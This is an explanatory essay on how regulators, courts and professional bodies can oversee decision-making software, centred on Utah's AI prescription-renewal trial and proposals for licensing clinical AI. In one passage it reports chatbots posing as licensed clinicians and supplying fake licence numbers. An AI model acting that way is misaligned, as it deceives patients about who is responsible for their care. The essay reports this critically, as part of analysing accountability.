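# How regulators, inspectors, courts and professional bodies can oversee software that makes decisions

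## How human decision-makers are overseen, and what changes when software decides

Societies already have checks on doctors, lawyers, drivers, bankers and officials, and oversight of automated decisions extends these checks to software. People in those jobs can do serious harm by deciding badly, so the law restricts who may decide, requires them to keep records and gives anyone they injure a way to seek redress. Computer programs now do some of the same work, such as calculating welfare payments, screening air travellers and, in one American state, renewing prescriptions. The institutions that supervise such decisions developed to oversee people, who sit exams, worry about their careers and mostly make different mistakes from one another.

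A software component is a program that makes or shapes one step of a decision affecting people, and one product may contain several. An oversight institution is a regulator, inspectorate, court, auditor or professional body with the power to check and correct such decisions.

### What oversight of a person consists of

American medicine is subject to nearly every form of oversight. Practising medicine is a privilege that each state grants by statute, as the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) explains, and the statute makes a state medical board responsible for regulating doctors.

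Oversight of doctors begins with entry to the profession. According to FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*, every state board requires a medical degree, a national examination and at least one year of postgraduate training. Most boards give trainees a permit to practise only under supervision within their training programme. Fully licensed doctors must renew their licence, usually every one or two years, and in nearly all states they must show that they have continued their education.

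A licence also limits its holder to a scope of practice, meaning the tasks, people and conditions for which they may act. A pharmacist, for example, may do some of what a doctor does, under narrower conditions. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told Fierce Healthcare that for most practitioners these limits are "kind of sacred and legally defined" (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*).

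Once a doctor is in practice, nobody watches most consultations, so oversight depends on records and on people speaking up. Inspectors and investigators reconstruct a decision from the chart, which is why FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists inadequate record keeping among its examples of unprofessional conduct. Patients, colleagues, hospitals and other states' boards can complain to the state medical board. The board can investigate, hold a hearing, and then reprimand or fine the doctor, require training, impose probation, remove only the right to prescribe, or suspend or revoke the licence. If patients face immediate danger, it can suspend the licence first and investigate afterwards. The doctor has a right to a fair hearing and can ask a court to review the board's decision.

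The institutions behind these functions are easy to confuse:

- A regulator, such as a medical board, grants permission to act and can take it away.
- A professional body certifies skill. American specialty boards do this, and a doctor can lawfully practise without their certificate, though hospitals often want to see one.
- An inspector examines how an organisation works and reports what is wrong, often without any power to punish.
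- A public auditor checks whether a government programme follows the law and spends money properly, typically by pulling a sample of files.
- A court settles disputes, awards compensation and decides whether regulators and agencies have themselves acted lawfully.

Different overseers can reach different findings about the same event. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) warns that a malpractice settlement is an unreliable sign of incompetence, because insurers sometimes settle for reasons unrelated to the claim's merits. Medical boards use settlements as a prompt to investigate.

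### One prescription renewal, twice

When a patient is running out of blood-pressure tablets, the doctor ideally opens the chart, checks recent blood tests and readings, looks for new diagnoses or drugs, and signs the renewal. In practice, the review is often less thorough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes queues in which a covering clinician approves requests with limited review of recent results, though it notes that national data on the depth of review are scarce. In most states, a pharmacist who cannot reach the prescriber may extend many prescriptions based on the dispensing history alone. Software therefore competes with a fairly hurried human process. But even a person who signs in a hurry has passed professional exams, acts within a scope of practice, leaves an entry in the chart, and can face a complaint, a hearing or a lawsuit.

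Software can handle the same renewal in a Utah trial. State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported, but Utah waived its requirements for the trial and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it would not intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. Doctronic developed the software and is also its operator, meaning the organisation that puts it to use and controls its settings.

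An outside firm verifies the patient's identity. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and image-recognition software reads the name, drug and dose. The system queries Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. A chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works, and checks for side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. Finally, the system applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

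Software has no obvious counterpart to the entry test. Doctronic offered a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which its software's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Those figures are respectable, but diagnosing a new patient is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. Matt Pavelle, who signed the agreement as Doctronic's chief executive, also co-wrote the study.

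Limits on scope of practice carry over to software better. The agreement allows the software only to renew existing prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Such limits are harder to maintain for general-purpose software. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, and Bressman, Shachar and Stern argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that models usable in any field of medicine strain the clearance system.

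When software decides, records improve in some ways and get worse in others. Doctronic has committed to logging every decision point, which is more than any doctor does. But Utah released the software from a telehealth provider's duty to generate and keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The software also has less information than a doctor with a chart. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the chart as a clinical narrative and the Surescripts data as a fill record. A hospital may have stopped a drug last week while the dispensing data still show an active prescription. An inspector will learn almost nothing from visiting the premises, because the evidence is in the logs and in the program as it was when it produced them.

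Patients can still complain to the state office, because Doctronic must tell them how to reach it before the renewal starts. But fewer people might complain, because a careless doctor works among nurses and colleagues who may notice, while the software deals only with the patient and the pharmacist.

Professional discipline is weakened the most. Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against this use of the software. It also agreed not to pursue a doctor for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber on the renewals, provided that the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or with other providers. Utah can end the agreement at any time, which amounts to revocation, but it has no milder sanctions. Patients can still sue, but they must show what happened inside a program. Courts have handled that question badly before, most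 notoriously in Britain's Post Office Horizon case, where faulty accounting software helped to convict innocent people.

### What kind of thing is deciding

Some of these gaps come from one state's contract, and a better contract could close them. Others come from the nature of software, and knowing how programs reach a result helps explain them.

In rule-based software, a programmer writes the conditions, such as "approve if the drug is on the list, the dose has not changed and the patient reports no new symptoms." Someone who knows the subject can read the rules and find the wrong one. In learned software, developers instead give a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. No line of the finished program states how it treats a particular drug interaction, so the practical way to find out is to test it on cases. The language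 models behind conversational programs are learned software that generates text. Many products combine the two types, for example by using a learned interviewer with a fixed list of permitted drugs.

Software can change overnight, when an update replaces one version, or fixed state of the program, with another. A doctor who renews a licence after two years is recognisably the person who passed the exam, but a program with the same name may behave very differently after an update. Doctronic's proposal provides for regular changes to its guidelines and safety settings, and for feeding clinical outcomes back into training. Performance can also change without an update, because the patients or the incoming data have changed. Any change in performance after approval is called drift.

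Responsibility is also split among more parties. A single prescription renewal in Utah relies on an identity firm, a dispensing network, image recognition, a conversational program and the pharmacy's own systems. A dosing error could arise at several of these points, and each supplier may be able to show that its own part worked as specified.

Sanctions on people work partly by removing the dangerous ones and partly by deterring the rest. Dangerous software can also be removed, but the threat of a sanction doesn't deter it because it has no income or reputation to protect. Any deterrent has to act on the accountable party, the person or organisation that the law holds answerable for what the software does.

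Hearings and appeals assume that a decision-maker can explain the decision and that someone can test the explanation. A rule-based program can list the rules it applied. A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer. Doctors also rationalise their decisions, but a tribunal can cross-examine a doctor under oath and compare the testimony with how that doctor treated other patients.

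Software does have one large advantage, which is that examiners can test it more thoroughly than they can test a doctor. An examiner can't put a doctor through ten thousand test cases, and a doctor would probably notice if the same patient came back with only the age changed. Examiners can run both tests on a fixed version of a program before it is used on real patients, and run the identical cases again after an update.

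### Shared error

Every copy of a software version is the same, so one fault repeats in every similar case. This is called shared error. Suppose 100 doctors each renew 1,000 prescriptions, and 2% of each doctor's renewals involve a certain drug interaction. A doctor who wrongly believes the combination is harmless makes 20 errors, while a single software version with the same fault that handles all 100,000 renewals makes 2,000.

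Software is not necessarily more dangerous on average. Suppose that each doctor has a 1% chance of holding the wrong belief, independently of the others, and that the software has a 1% chance of containing the fault. The expected number of bad renewals is then 20 in both cases (100 × 0.01 × 20 for the doctors and 0.01 × 2,000 for the software). But the doctors will almost always produce between none and 80, while the software has a 99% chance of producing none and a 1% chance of producing 2,000. Real doctors share textbooks and guidelines, so their mistakes are not fully independent and the difference in spread is smaller than in this example.

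Software can also score well overall while making the same error in every case of one kind. The faulty version gets 98% of its renewals right, and a regulator who looked only at that figure might well approve it, although it fails every patient who has the interaction. Still, its error is much easier to catch than a single doctor's, provided the reviewer would recognise the mistake. A random sample of 100 of the software's renewals has about an 87% chance of containing at least one bad one. The chance is about 2% for a sample of 100 drawn from all the doctors' renewals when only one doctor makes the mistake.

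*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes an error that arose while the department was replacing its hospitals' patient-record system one site at a time. When prescriptions from sites on the new system went through a mail-order pharmacy, a coding error by the supplier, Oracle Health, attached wrong identification numbers to some drugs. Patients received the right medicines, but hospitals still on the old system used those numbers to check automatically for interactions, duplicate orders and allergies, so the checks ran on false data.

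The fault dated back to October 2020 but was not discovered until 31 March 2023, when a clinician received a warning about an interaction that staff could see did not exist. The discovery was partly luck, because a missing warning would not have drawn attention. Oracle Health had tested the link using the department's plan, which covered whether data was sent but not whether it was still accurate when clinicians at the old sites used it. A patch issued within a week stopped new errors but did not correct the existing ones, and in December 2023 the records of about 120,000 patients were still wrong. About 67,000 of those patients had received care and prescriptions at hospitals on the old system, and the department did not know whether any had been harmed.

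### Citron's argument about procedure

Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, gave an early general statement of the problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), focusing on government benefits. A commentary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center welcomed the article as "the opening chapter" of a new field of legal study.

Citron starts from the distinction in American administrative law between making general rules and deciding individual cases. An agency must consult the public when it makes a rule, and it must give a person notice and a chance to object when it decides that person's case. Lawyers call this second requirement due process. Each procedure makes up for the limits of the other, since nobody gets an individual hearing on a general rule because the public had its say when the agency made it. Citron argues that automation combines rulemaking and individual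 decisions without following the safeguards of either. Programmers change a rule when they translate it into code, usually without meaning to. Federal law, for example, limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, and a programmer might be tempted to code the limit without the exceptions. The result is a new policy that no official adopted and the public could not see, which the software then applies to everyone.

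Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. Others gave food stamps to ineligible students. State programmers maintained the rules, while a private vendor ran the engine that applied them. Caseworkers who saw the errors entered fictitious data to get round them. The state auditor sampled files and found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases.

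A hearing should catch such errors, but Citron gives two reasons why it often will not. First, hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Second, courts decide how much procedure a person is owed using a test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The test weighs the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit one case at a time, so it misses the total harm from an error that affects many people. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault that cost one claimant $500. No court would order that expense for the one claimant, even if the same fault had cost 2,000 people a total of $1 million.

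Courts can order agencies to fix faulty software, as Citron's own material shows. In 2006 a federal court ordered New York City agencies to repair a benefits program whose menu omitted a category of eligible immigrants, including battered spouses, and so kept them from getting food stamps. Mistakes also occurred before automation. Colorado's error rate for food stamps was about 2.9% before the software and 7.4% a year after its launch, against a national rate of 5.5%. Citron could count the software's wrong rules from the system's own release notes, but no comparable list exists of the wrong beliefs that caseworkers held before automation.

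Citron proposed moving part of the burden from the claimant to the state through a form of quality control, in which officials look for faults themselves instead of waiting for an injured person to prove one. Colorado's software was rule-based, so anyone with access could find its mistakes by reading the rules. Learned software cannot be checked this way. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to programs that score people by prediction, and asked that regulators be able to test these systems for accuracy and fairness.

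## Deciding who holds the licence and answers for the software

Citron wanted officials to look for faults before an injured person had to prove one. When officials miss a fault, someone still has to pay for the harm, and the regulator needs someone it can punish, so the law has to name an accountable party. American legislators are far from agreeing on who that should be. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that they introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 22 states had enacted 33 of them by the end of July.

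Five answers are in circulation:

- The human professional who uses the software stays answerable.
- The state licenses the firm that operates it.
- The state licenses the software itself, much as it licenses a clinician.
- A regulator approves the software as a product.
- Only human beings may hold licences.

Most real schemes combine two or more of these. They also have to decide who holds the licence, which determines who may act and whom the regulator can discipline, and who is liable for compensating an injured person. These can be different parties.

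### Keeping the professional answerable

The Federation of State Medical Boards adopted a policy in April 2024 under which doctors who use AI accept responsibility for responding properly to its output and should be able to give reasons for following it. Texas has a similar law. Since September 2025, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*, practitioners there may use AI for diagnosis or treatment only within the scope of their licence, and only if they personally review everything it generates before making a clinical decision.

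Making the doctor answer for the software needs no new institution. The board already has the doctor's file and the power to suspend, and the patient knows whom to name in a complaint. This arrangement suits software that makes suggestions. In the talk *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, Sherman (2026), a lawyer at the federation giving personal views, describes such cases as judgment questions that boards already review. Sherman thinks the existing analysis "starts to strain" when software acts without a person checking each step. A board has authority over the professional, but whether it also has authority over the tool depends on the wording of each state's statute.

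A doctor may have to answer for an error that nobody in the doctor's position could have seen. Blame can also depend on facts that only the developer knows well. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Brown University researchers gave 652 adults different versions of a malpractice case. In every version, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but the figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

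*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, makes the more radical complaint that software working alone will probably outperform doctors working with software on the cognitive parts of medicine. This is a forecast, and the venture-capital firm Khosla Ventures hosts a copy of the piece on its website. If the forecast is right, a rule that keeps a doctor involved so that there is someone to blame would make care worse, as well as being unfair.

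People who defend professional responsibility can limit it to what the professional could have noticed. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, did so in a liability brief in October 2026. It would divide responsibility by each party's "authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Developers would answer for design, health systems for where and how they use the software, and doctors for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA represents doctors, whose responsibility this would reduce, but the division is sensible where a doctor actually reviews the output. If no doctor does, most of the responsibility has to go to a company.

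### Licensing the firm

A company, unlike a program, can hold a licence, buy insurance and lose money. The most detailed American scheme built on this idea is a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network through which conservative state legislators share draft laws, posted a version called the *Clinical AI Services Act* for its members to debate.

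In the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (August 2026 text), the licence holder is "a corporate or legal entity" that operates clinical AI services. Whether it needs a licence depends on how much the software does by itself and how ill the patient is. The bill expresses this through four autonomy levels, L0 to L3. L0 is for exempt services that choose to get a licence anyway, usually so they can bill for their work.

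| Patient's condition | Software gives information | Software suggests options | Software acts under supervision | Software acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt | Exempt | L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices, otherwise exempt | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | L1 if clinicians or patients rely on it in place of independent judgment | L2 | L3 |

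Each licence also has a class. Class A covers services that rely on state authority over medical practice and lack FDA clearance. Class B covers FDA-cleared software, which qualifies automatically. Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis. A program without FDA clearance that renewed blood-pressure prescriptions on its own would need a Class A licence at level L3.

Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), a memo on an earlier version of the bill, presents the Class A licence, the bill's most ambitious part, as a way to launch software "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances." The theory is that states regulate medical practice and the FDA regulates devices, so a state can permit the software by classifying it as practice. But under federal law, software can count as a device because of what its maker intends it to do, and a state can't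 change that by classifying it differently. The bill itself disclaims any authority for conduct that federal law expressly prohibits.

A new licence is provisional for two years. During that time the state may limit the region, the number of patients or the conditions treated, or require a doctor to confirm a set number of cases first. The company gets a full licence when its software performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". This is staged authorisation, in which permission widens in steps as the software meets set results under supervision. With a doctor's referral or attestation, however, the bill lets the service treat people outside those limits if they live in an area short of clinicians, have several chronic conditions or cannot see a clinician in reasonable time. This generous exception weakens the staged approach, and it covers many of the patients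 an error would hurt most.

The regulator must also rule within 90 days of a complete application, or 120 where research ethics review is needed. If it misses the deadline, the company can obtain a temporary licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence lasts up to another 90 days.

Patients gain someone to sue, because treating a person who reasonably relies on the service creates a provider–patient relationship, with a duty of care and civil liability. The company must also carry malpractice insurance. The Cicero Institute fairly contrasts this with consumer health apps, which people already use without such protection.

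However, the insurance looks inadequate for an error that harms many patients. The bill suggests $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total as an example, plus a bond of at least $50,000. If one fault injured 100 patients at $500,000 each, the claims would total $50 million, and the policy would cover six of the 100 claims. But the bill tells applicants to take the number of patients into account, so a regulator could require far more insurance.

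Other provisions limit accountability. During the provisional period, the bill caps damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent, reckless or acted wilfully. Each company operating at L2 or L3 names a doctor as medical director, but the appointment alone does not make that doctor professionally liable for the software's output. The physician Azra Bihorac objects in the publication Nonalgorithmic that software then makes the decision while the only doctor in the structure is shielded from liability for it.

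A regulator can authorise a firm built around software and still know which professionals to discipline. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, a firm whose software helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator asked how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software is not allowed to propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases, and it needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors answer for what it produces, and the firm carries the insurance that any law firm must have. Garfield is weak evidence about medicine, because the stakes are fairly low and the alleged debtor can dispute the claim in court.

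The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides corporate responsibility between two roles, though one company can fill both. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives itself and must keep it safe after approval. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. Where no one in the vehicle is in charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems.

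Some self-driving vehicles will still carry a person who can take over. The Act protects this person from prosecution for the way the vehicle drove itself, but not for failing to take over after a proper request, or for neglecting duties such as insuring the vehicle. The Act also makes it a crime for the companies to give false safety information or withhold it, and managers can be guilty too. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer compensates the injured person first and then pursues whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to work out which component failed. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well this division of responsibility works.

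### Licensing the software like a clinician

Bressman and colleagues' 2025 proposal covers programs that can do many kinds of medical work. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* explains that the developer would get a licence for the base model, the general program on which other products are built, and the licensing authority would set its scope of practice. A company would therefore hold the licence, even though the licence describes what the software may do. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published their table matching clinicians' licensing to AI.

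The table begins with entry to practice. A clinician needs a degree, examinations and supervised training. The software would have to pass "AI national board examinations" and then a supervised pilot in accredited hospitals, similar to a residency. The examination would have to be new, because software can already do very well on questions like those used for doctors. Sherman notes that in January 2026 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, reported a perfect score on question sets in the style of the US medical licensing examination. A test on which a product can score 100% can't separate good software from better software, or show what happens when a patient leaves out important information. The pilot is likely to be more informative.

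The scope-of-practice row is the easiest to apply to software. The authority would list the functions the software may perform, such as reading images, and specify which patients it may be used for, how much autonomy it may have and what supervision it requires.

The next step is institutional credentialing. A licensed surgeon still needs a hospital's permission to perform a particular operation there. Similarly, a hospital's AI committee would decide which of the software's licensed functions to allow locally, monitor the results and switch the software off if they fell below a threshold. This would catch faults that arise from one hospital's records or equipment. It also assumes that the hospital has a competent committee, which a small rural hospital may not have.

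For continuing oversight, the developer would rerun updated tests each year and report clinical results. A year is a long gap between tests for a product that can change overnight, but a regulator could easily tie the tests to updates instead.

The last row covers discipline and liability. A board could put the software on probation, require a patch or new safeguards, or suspend or revoke its licence, and it would keep a public database of disciplined models. Where the licence is restricted or the function is high-risk, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable. As the software gains autonomy, for example in low-risk work, liability would move to the developer. This arrangement makes sense if clinicians really supervise the software. If supervision is nominal, the developer would be liable for mistakes in routine renewals but not in dangerous treatment, where the incentive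 to be careful matters most.

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) propose licensing software that acts without a clinician reviewing each case. They cite a shortage of doctors and rising demand for care, and argue that rules for fixed devices are a poor fit for adaptive, general-purpose systems. The licence would depend on continuing clinical evaluation. According to Penn LDI's summary, licensing matters most for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out unsupervised. The shortage is a good reason to want such software, but it does not show that the software is safe. If a patient sues over unsupervised work, there is also no supervising clinician to hold responsible.

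*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial that accompanied Bressman and colleagues' article, identifies two practical difficulties, which are defining the responsible parties and ensuring that regulators have enough expertise. The first is serious because one company may build the base model, another may adapt it for medicine and a third may add a plug-in. If the combined product gives a dangerous dose, putting the base model on probation could punish the wrong company and disrupt hundreds of harmless products. The best answer is to make one applicant accept responsibility for the assembled system, much as British law does for self-driving vehicles, but licensing the software is then hard to distinguish from licensing the firm. Expertise costs money, and the federal board that Bressman and colleagues would ideally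 create could at least spare 50 states from each having to buy it.

Supporters often compare the software with nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. The first American programme to train them opened in Colorado in 1965. States generally required a doctor's involvement at first and later relaxed the rules, some in stages. In 2014, for example, New York passed a law that dropped the requirement for a written agreement with a doctor for nurse practitioners with more than 3,600 hours of practice. The Cicero Institute cites this history as a precedent and expects doctors to resist competition from AI, as many did with nurse practitioners.

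The comparison with nurse practitioners supports giving software a limited scope and more independence as it gains experience, but it works less well for what happens afterwards. A nurse who has worked 3,600 hours keeps those skills in the next job, whereas software builds up its record as one version and may be replaced by another the following week. States could also relax the rules knowing that one nurse's misunderstanding would mostly harm that nurse's own patients, while an error in software can affect patients wherever it is used. And because nurse practitioners can be sued, disciplined and deterred, someone was still accountable when they practised independently.

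### Approving the software as a product

A manufacturer applies to the FDA to sell a device for a stated use and submits evidence, and the agency decides for the whole country without considering who is practising medicine. The manufacturer must then report serious malfunctions, and the agency can order a recall. The FDA has already allowed software that acts with some independence onto the market this way. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting them. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which Sherman lists as the first AI agent to be cleared. UpDoc adjusts insulin doses and orders laboratory tests between appointments, within limits that a clinician sets.

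One national decision, based on evidence gathered before patients are exposed, is much better than 50 states guessing. But national approval is poorly suited to software with a broad range of uses, which led Bressman and colleagues to look for an alternative. A conversational program may discuss a rash and a chemotherapy dose in the same minute, and no application for approval can list all its possible uses. Approval is also little evidence that a particular hospital has set the product up properly.

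Regulatory approval can weaken a patient's legal position. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. The lighter clearance that most AI tools receive generally gives manufacturers no such protection, so a move towards stricter review could leave an injured patient with fewer people to sue.

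UpDoc suggests a way around the problem of breadth, since limits set by a clinician can give an open-ended program a definable job. Product approval can also be one part of a larger scheme. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off if the state permitted it and the FDA had authorised the product. These two approvals would not settle who pays if the software harms a patient.

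### Reserving licences for humans

In August 2026, Washington State's medical commission was drafting a policy to affirm that only humans can hold licences, Sherman reported. Some doctors want to go further. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted to the association in March, calls for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Even in Utah, Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, said in November 2024 that licensing chatbots was neither feasible for the state nor wise at that point, according to Route Fifty's *As AI in mental health evolves, one states wants to regulate it* (2024).

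Patients take a medical licence to mean that a trained person is responsible for the advice and can lose their livelihood over it. Software can exploit that trust. Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May 2026 to stop its bots from posing as licensed clinicians, after test bots supplied fake Pennsylvania licence numbers on request. If software also had real licence numbers, the public would find it harder to tell licensed clinicians from bots posing as them.

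A rule about who may hold a licence does not settle who is responsible when software acts without one. Regulators who applied the rule strictly would ban every program that treats patients without a clinician's decision, including any that proved safer than clinicians working in a hurry, while a loose application would leave those programs outside the licensing system.

The AMA's governance framework of October 2026 offers a compromise. It accepts that AI may perform clinical functions and uses the word "licensure", but a footnote, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, defines this as authorisation to operate "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". Humans would keep the professional title, and the state could still control the software through a permit, which answers the worry about a ban. The permit would still need to name a responsible company.

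### Making liability follow control in Utah

Utah's newest proposal starts with the question of who controls the software. The state's AI office worked with Representative Dave Shallenberger on draft legislation called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" and posted it on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session. It has no bill number yet, and the office describes it as "not set in stone".

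Nonalgorithmic sets out its three classes, which depend on what the software does before a clinician decides:

- Assistive systems draft notes or suggest a diagnosis. They take no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision".
- Directive systems carry out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, following an approved written protocol.
- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review, which means a qualified person's judgment of the specific output before it takes effect.

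Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, Utah's form of regulatory sandbox, which relaxes a rule for a named product for a limited time and under supervision. Doctronic's prescription renewals already run under such an agreement. The draft would forbid any of these agreements from waiving malpractice liability. Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic request in November 2026, so on a plain reading the software would count as assistive for now. It would move into a class with heavier liability once renewals began to go out before anyone had looked at them.

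A clinician who acted on a wrong output from an assistive system would have a presumption in their favour, provided nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could defeat the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect hospitals or developers.

When a system acts before review, whoever controls it could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone with "authority or practical ability to deploy, configure, direct, constrain, or disable the system." The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, whereas Utah law ordinarily limits each defendant to its own share of the fault. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds the developer 30% responsible and the hospital 70%, but the developer is bankrupt. The ordinary rule would leave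 the patient $300,000 short. Under the draft, the hospital would pay the whole sum and bear the risk of not getting the developer's share back.

The rule fits the aim stated in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work*, which is to hold the real decision-maker responsible even when someone else would be easier to blame. But its breadth could cause problems. It plainly seems to cover a hospital that configures the system, and it might also cover a doctor who can switch the system off for one patient. Worse, a hospital could try to escape liability by giving up its ability to disable the software, a control patients would want it to keep. Other parts of the draft discourage this. A hospital would have to record in writing who may act on each tool's output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, and who is told when it fails, and its operating licence would depend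 on compliance. The drafters could remove the remaining incentive to give up control by requiring every hospital to keep an off switch and excluding from the rule clinicians whose only power is to use it.

### Choosing the accountable party in one case

Suppose a developer sells a hospital a program that adjusts doses of digoxin, a heart drug that the kidneys remove from the body. The instructions require a kidney test no more than three months old. The hospital's laboratory is overstretched, so the hospital changes the limit to twelve months. A cardiologist enrols a patient and receives a monthly list of dose changes that have already taken effect. The patient's kidneys begin to fail, the program raises the dose based on a nine-month-old test, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

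A legislator writing the rules, or a hospital signing the contract, could work out who should answer by asking these questions in order:

1. Did a qualified person judge this dose before the patient took it? The cardiologist did not, so the cardiologist should answer for enrolling a suitable patient and for ignoring any warning in the monthly list, but not for the dose itself.
2. Who could have prevented the error? The hospital could have kept the three-month limit. The developer could have locked the setting or made the program stop when the test was too old. Both had control.
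3. What did each of them know? The hospital knew that its tests were late. If the developer had warned it that old results led to dangerous doses, the hospital's share of the blame grows. If the developer had found this in testing and kept quiet, the developer's does.
4. Who can pay, and who has something to lose? The hospital has insurance and an operating licence. A young software company may have neither much money nor a licence, in which case the state should require enough insurance before the first patient is enrolled.
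5. Whom can the patient sue without first reconstructing the fault? Either company, for the full amount, leaving the two to divide the bill between themselves.
6. Does the contract undo these answers? The developer may have made the hospital promise to cover its legal losses, a term known as an indemnification clause. The AMA's brief takes aim at such clauses, as Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reported, because they can return the whole cost to the party with less bargaining power.

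The order of the questions matters because starting with who can pay would usually lead to the hospital, while starting with whose name is on the patient's chart would lead to the cardiologist. Here the hospital should answer to the regulator for how it ran the program, the developer should answer to the regulator for how it built the program, and both should be liable to the patient. If the cardiologist had approved each dose with the date of the kidney test on the screen and time to read it, the answer to the first question would change, and the cardiologist would share the blame.

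## Checking that a human reviewer really oversees the software

In the digoxin case, the cardiologist's share of the blame depended on whether the cardiologist had actually reviewed the dose. Many legal rules now depend on whether a person actually reviewed the software's output. Texas requires practitioners to review everything their software generates. Several states require human oversight when insurers use AI in refusing a claim or a treatment, according to an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). In Utah, a licensed practitioner still authorises every Doctronic renewal. A signature on each case shows only that somebody was present, so an inspector also needs to know whether that person would have found a mistake.

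People working on arms control faced the same problem earlier. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The phrase still has no agreed definition, but most definitions require that a person understand the system, have time to make an informed choice and be able to change the result.

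### What three sets of rules count as review

Utah's draft legislation of November 2026 is unusually specific. A licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five arrangements that do not count:

- spot checks on some of the outputs
- checks made once the patient has already received the output
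- confirmation that the software ran or that someone filled in the form, and nothing more
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing
- review by someone whose caseload is too heavy, or who lacks the time or information to judge each output properly.

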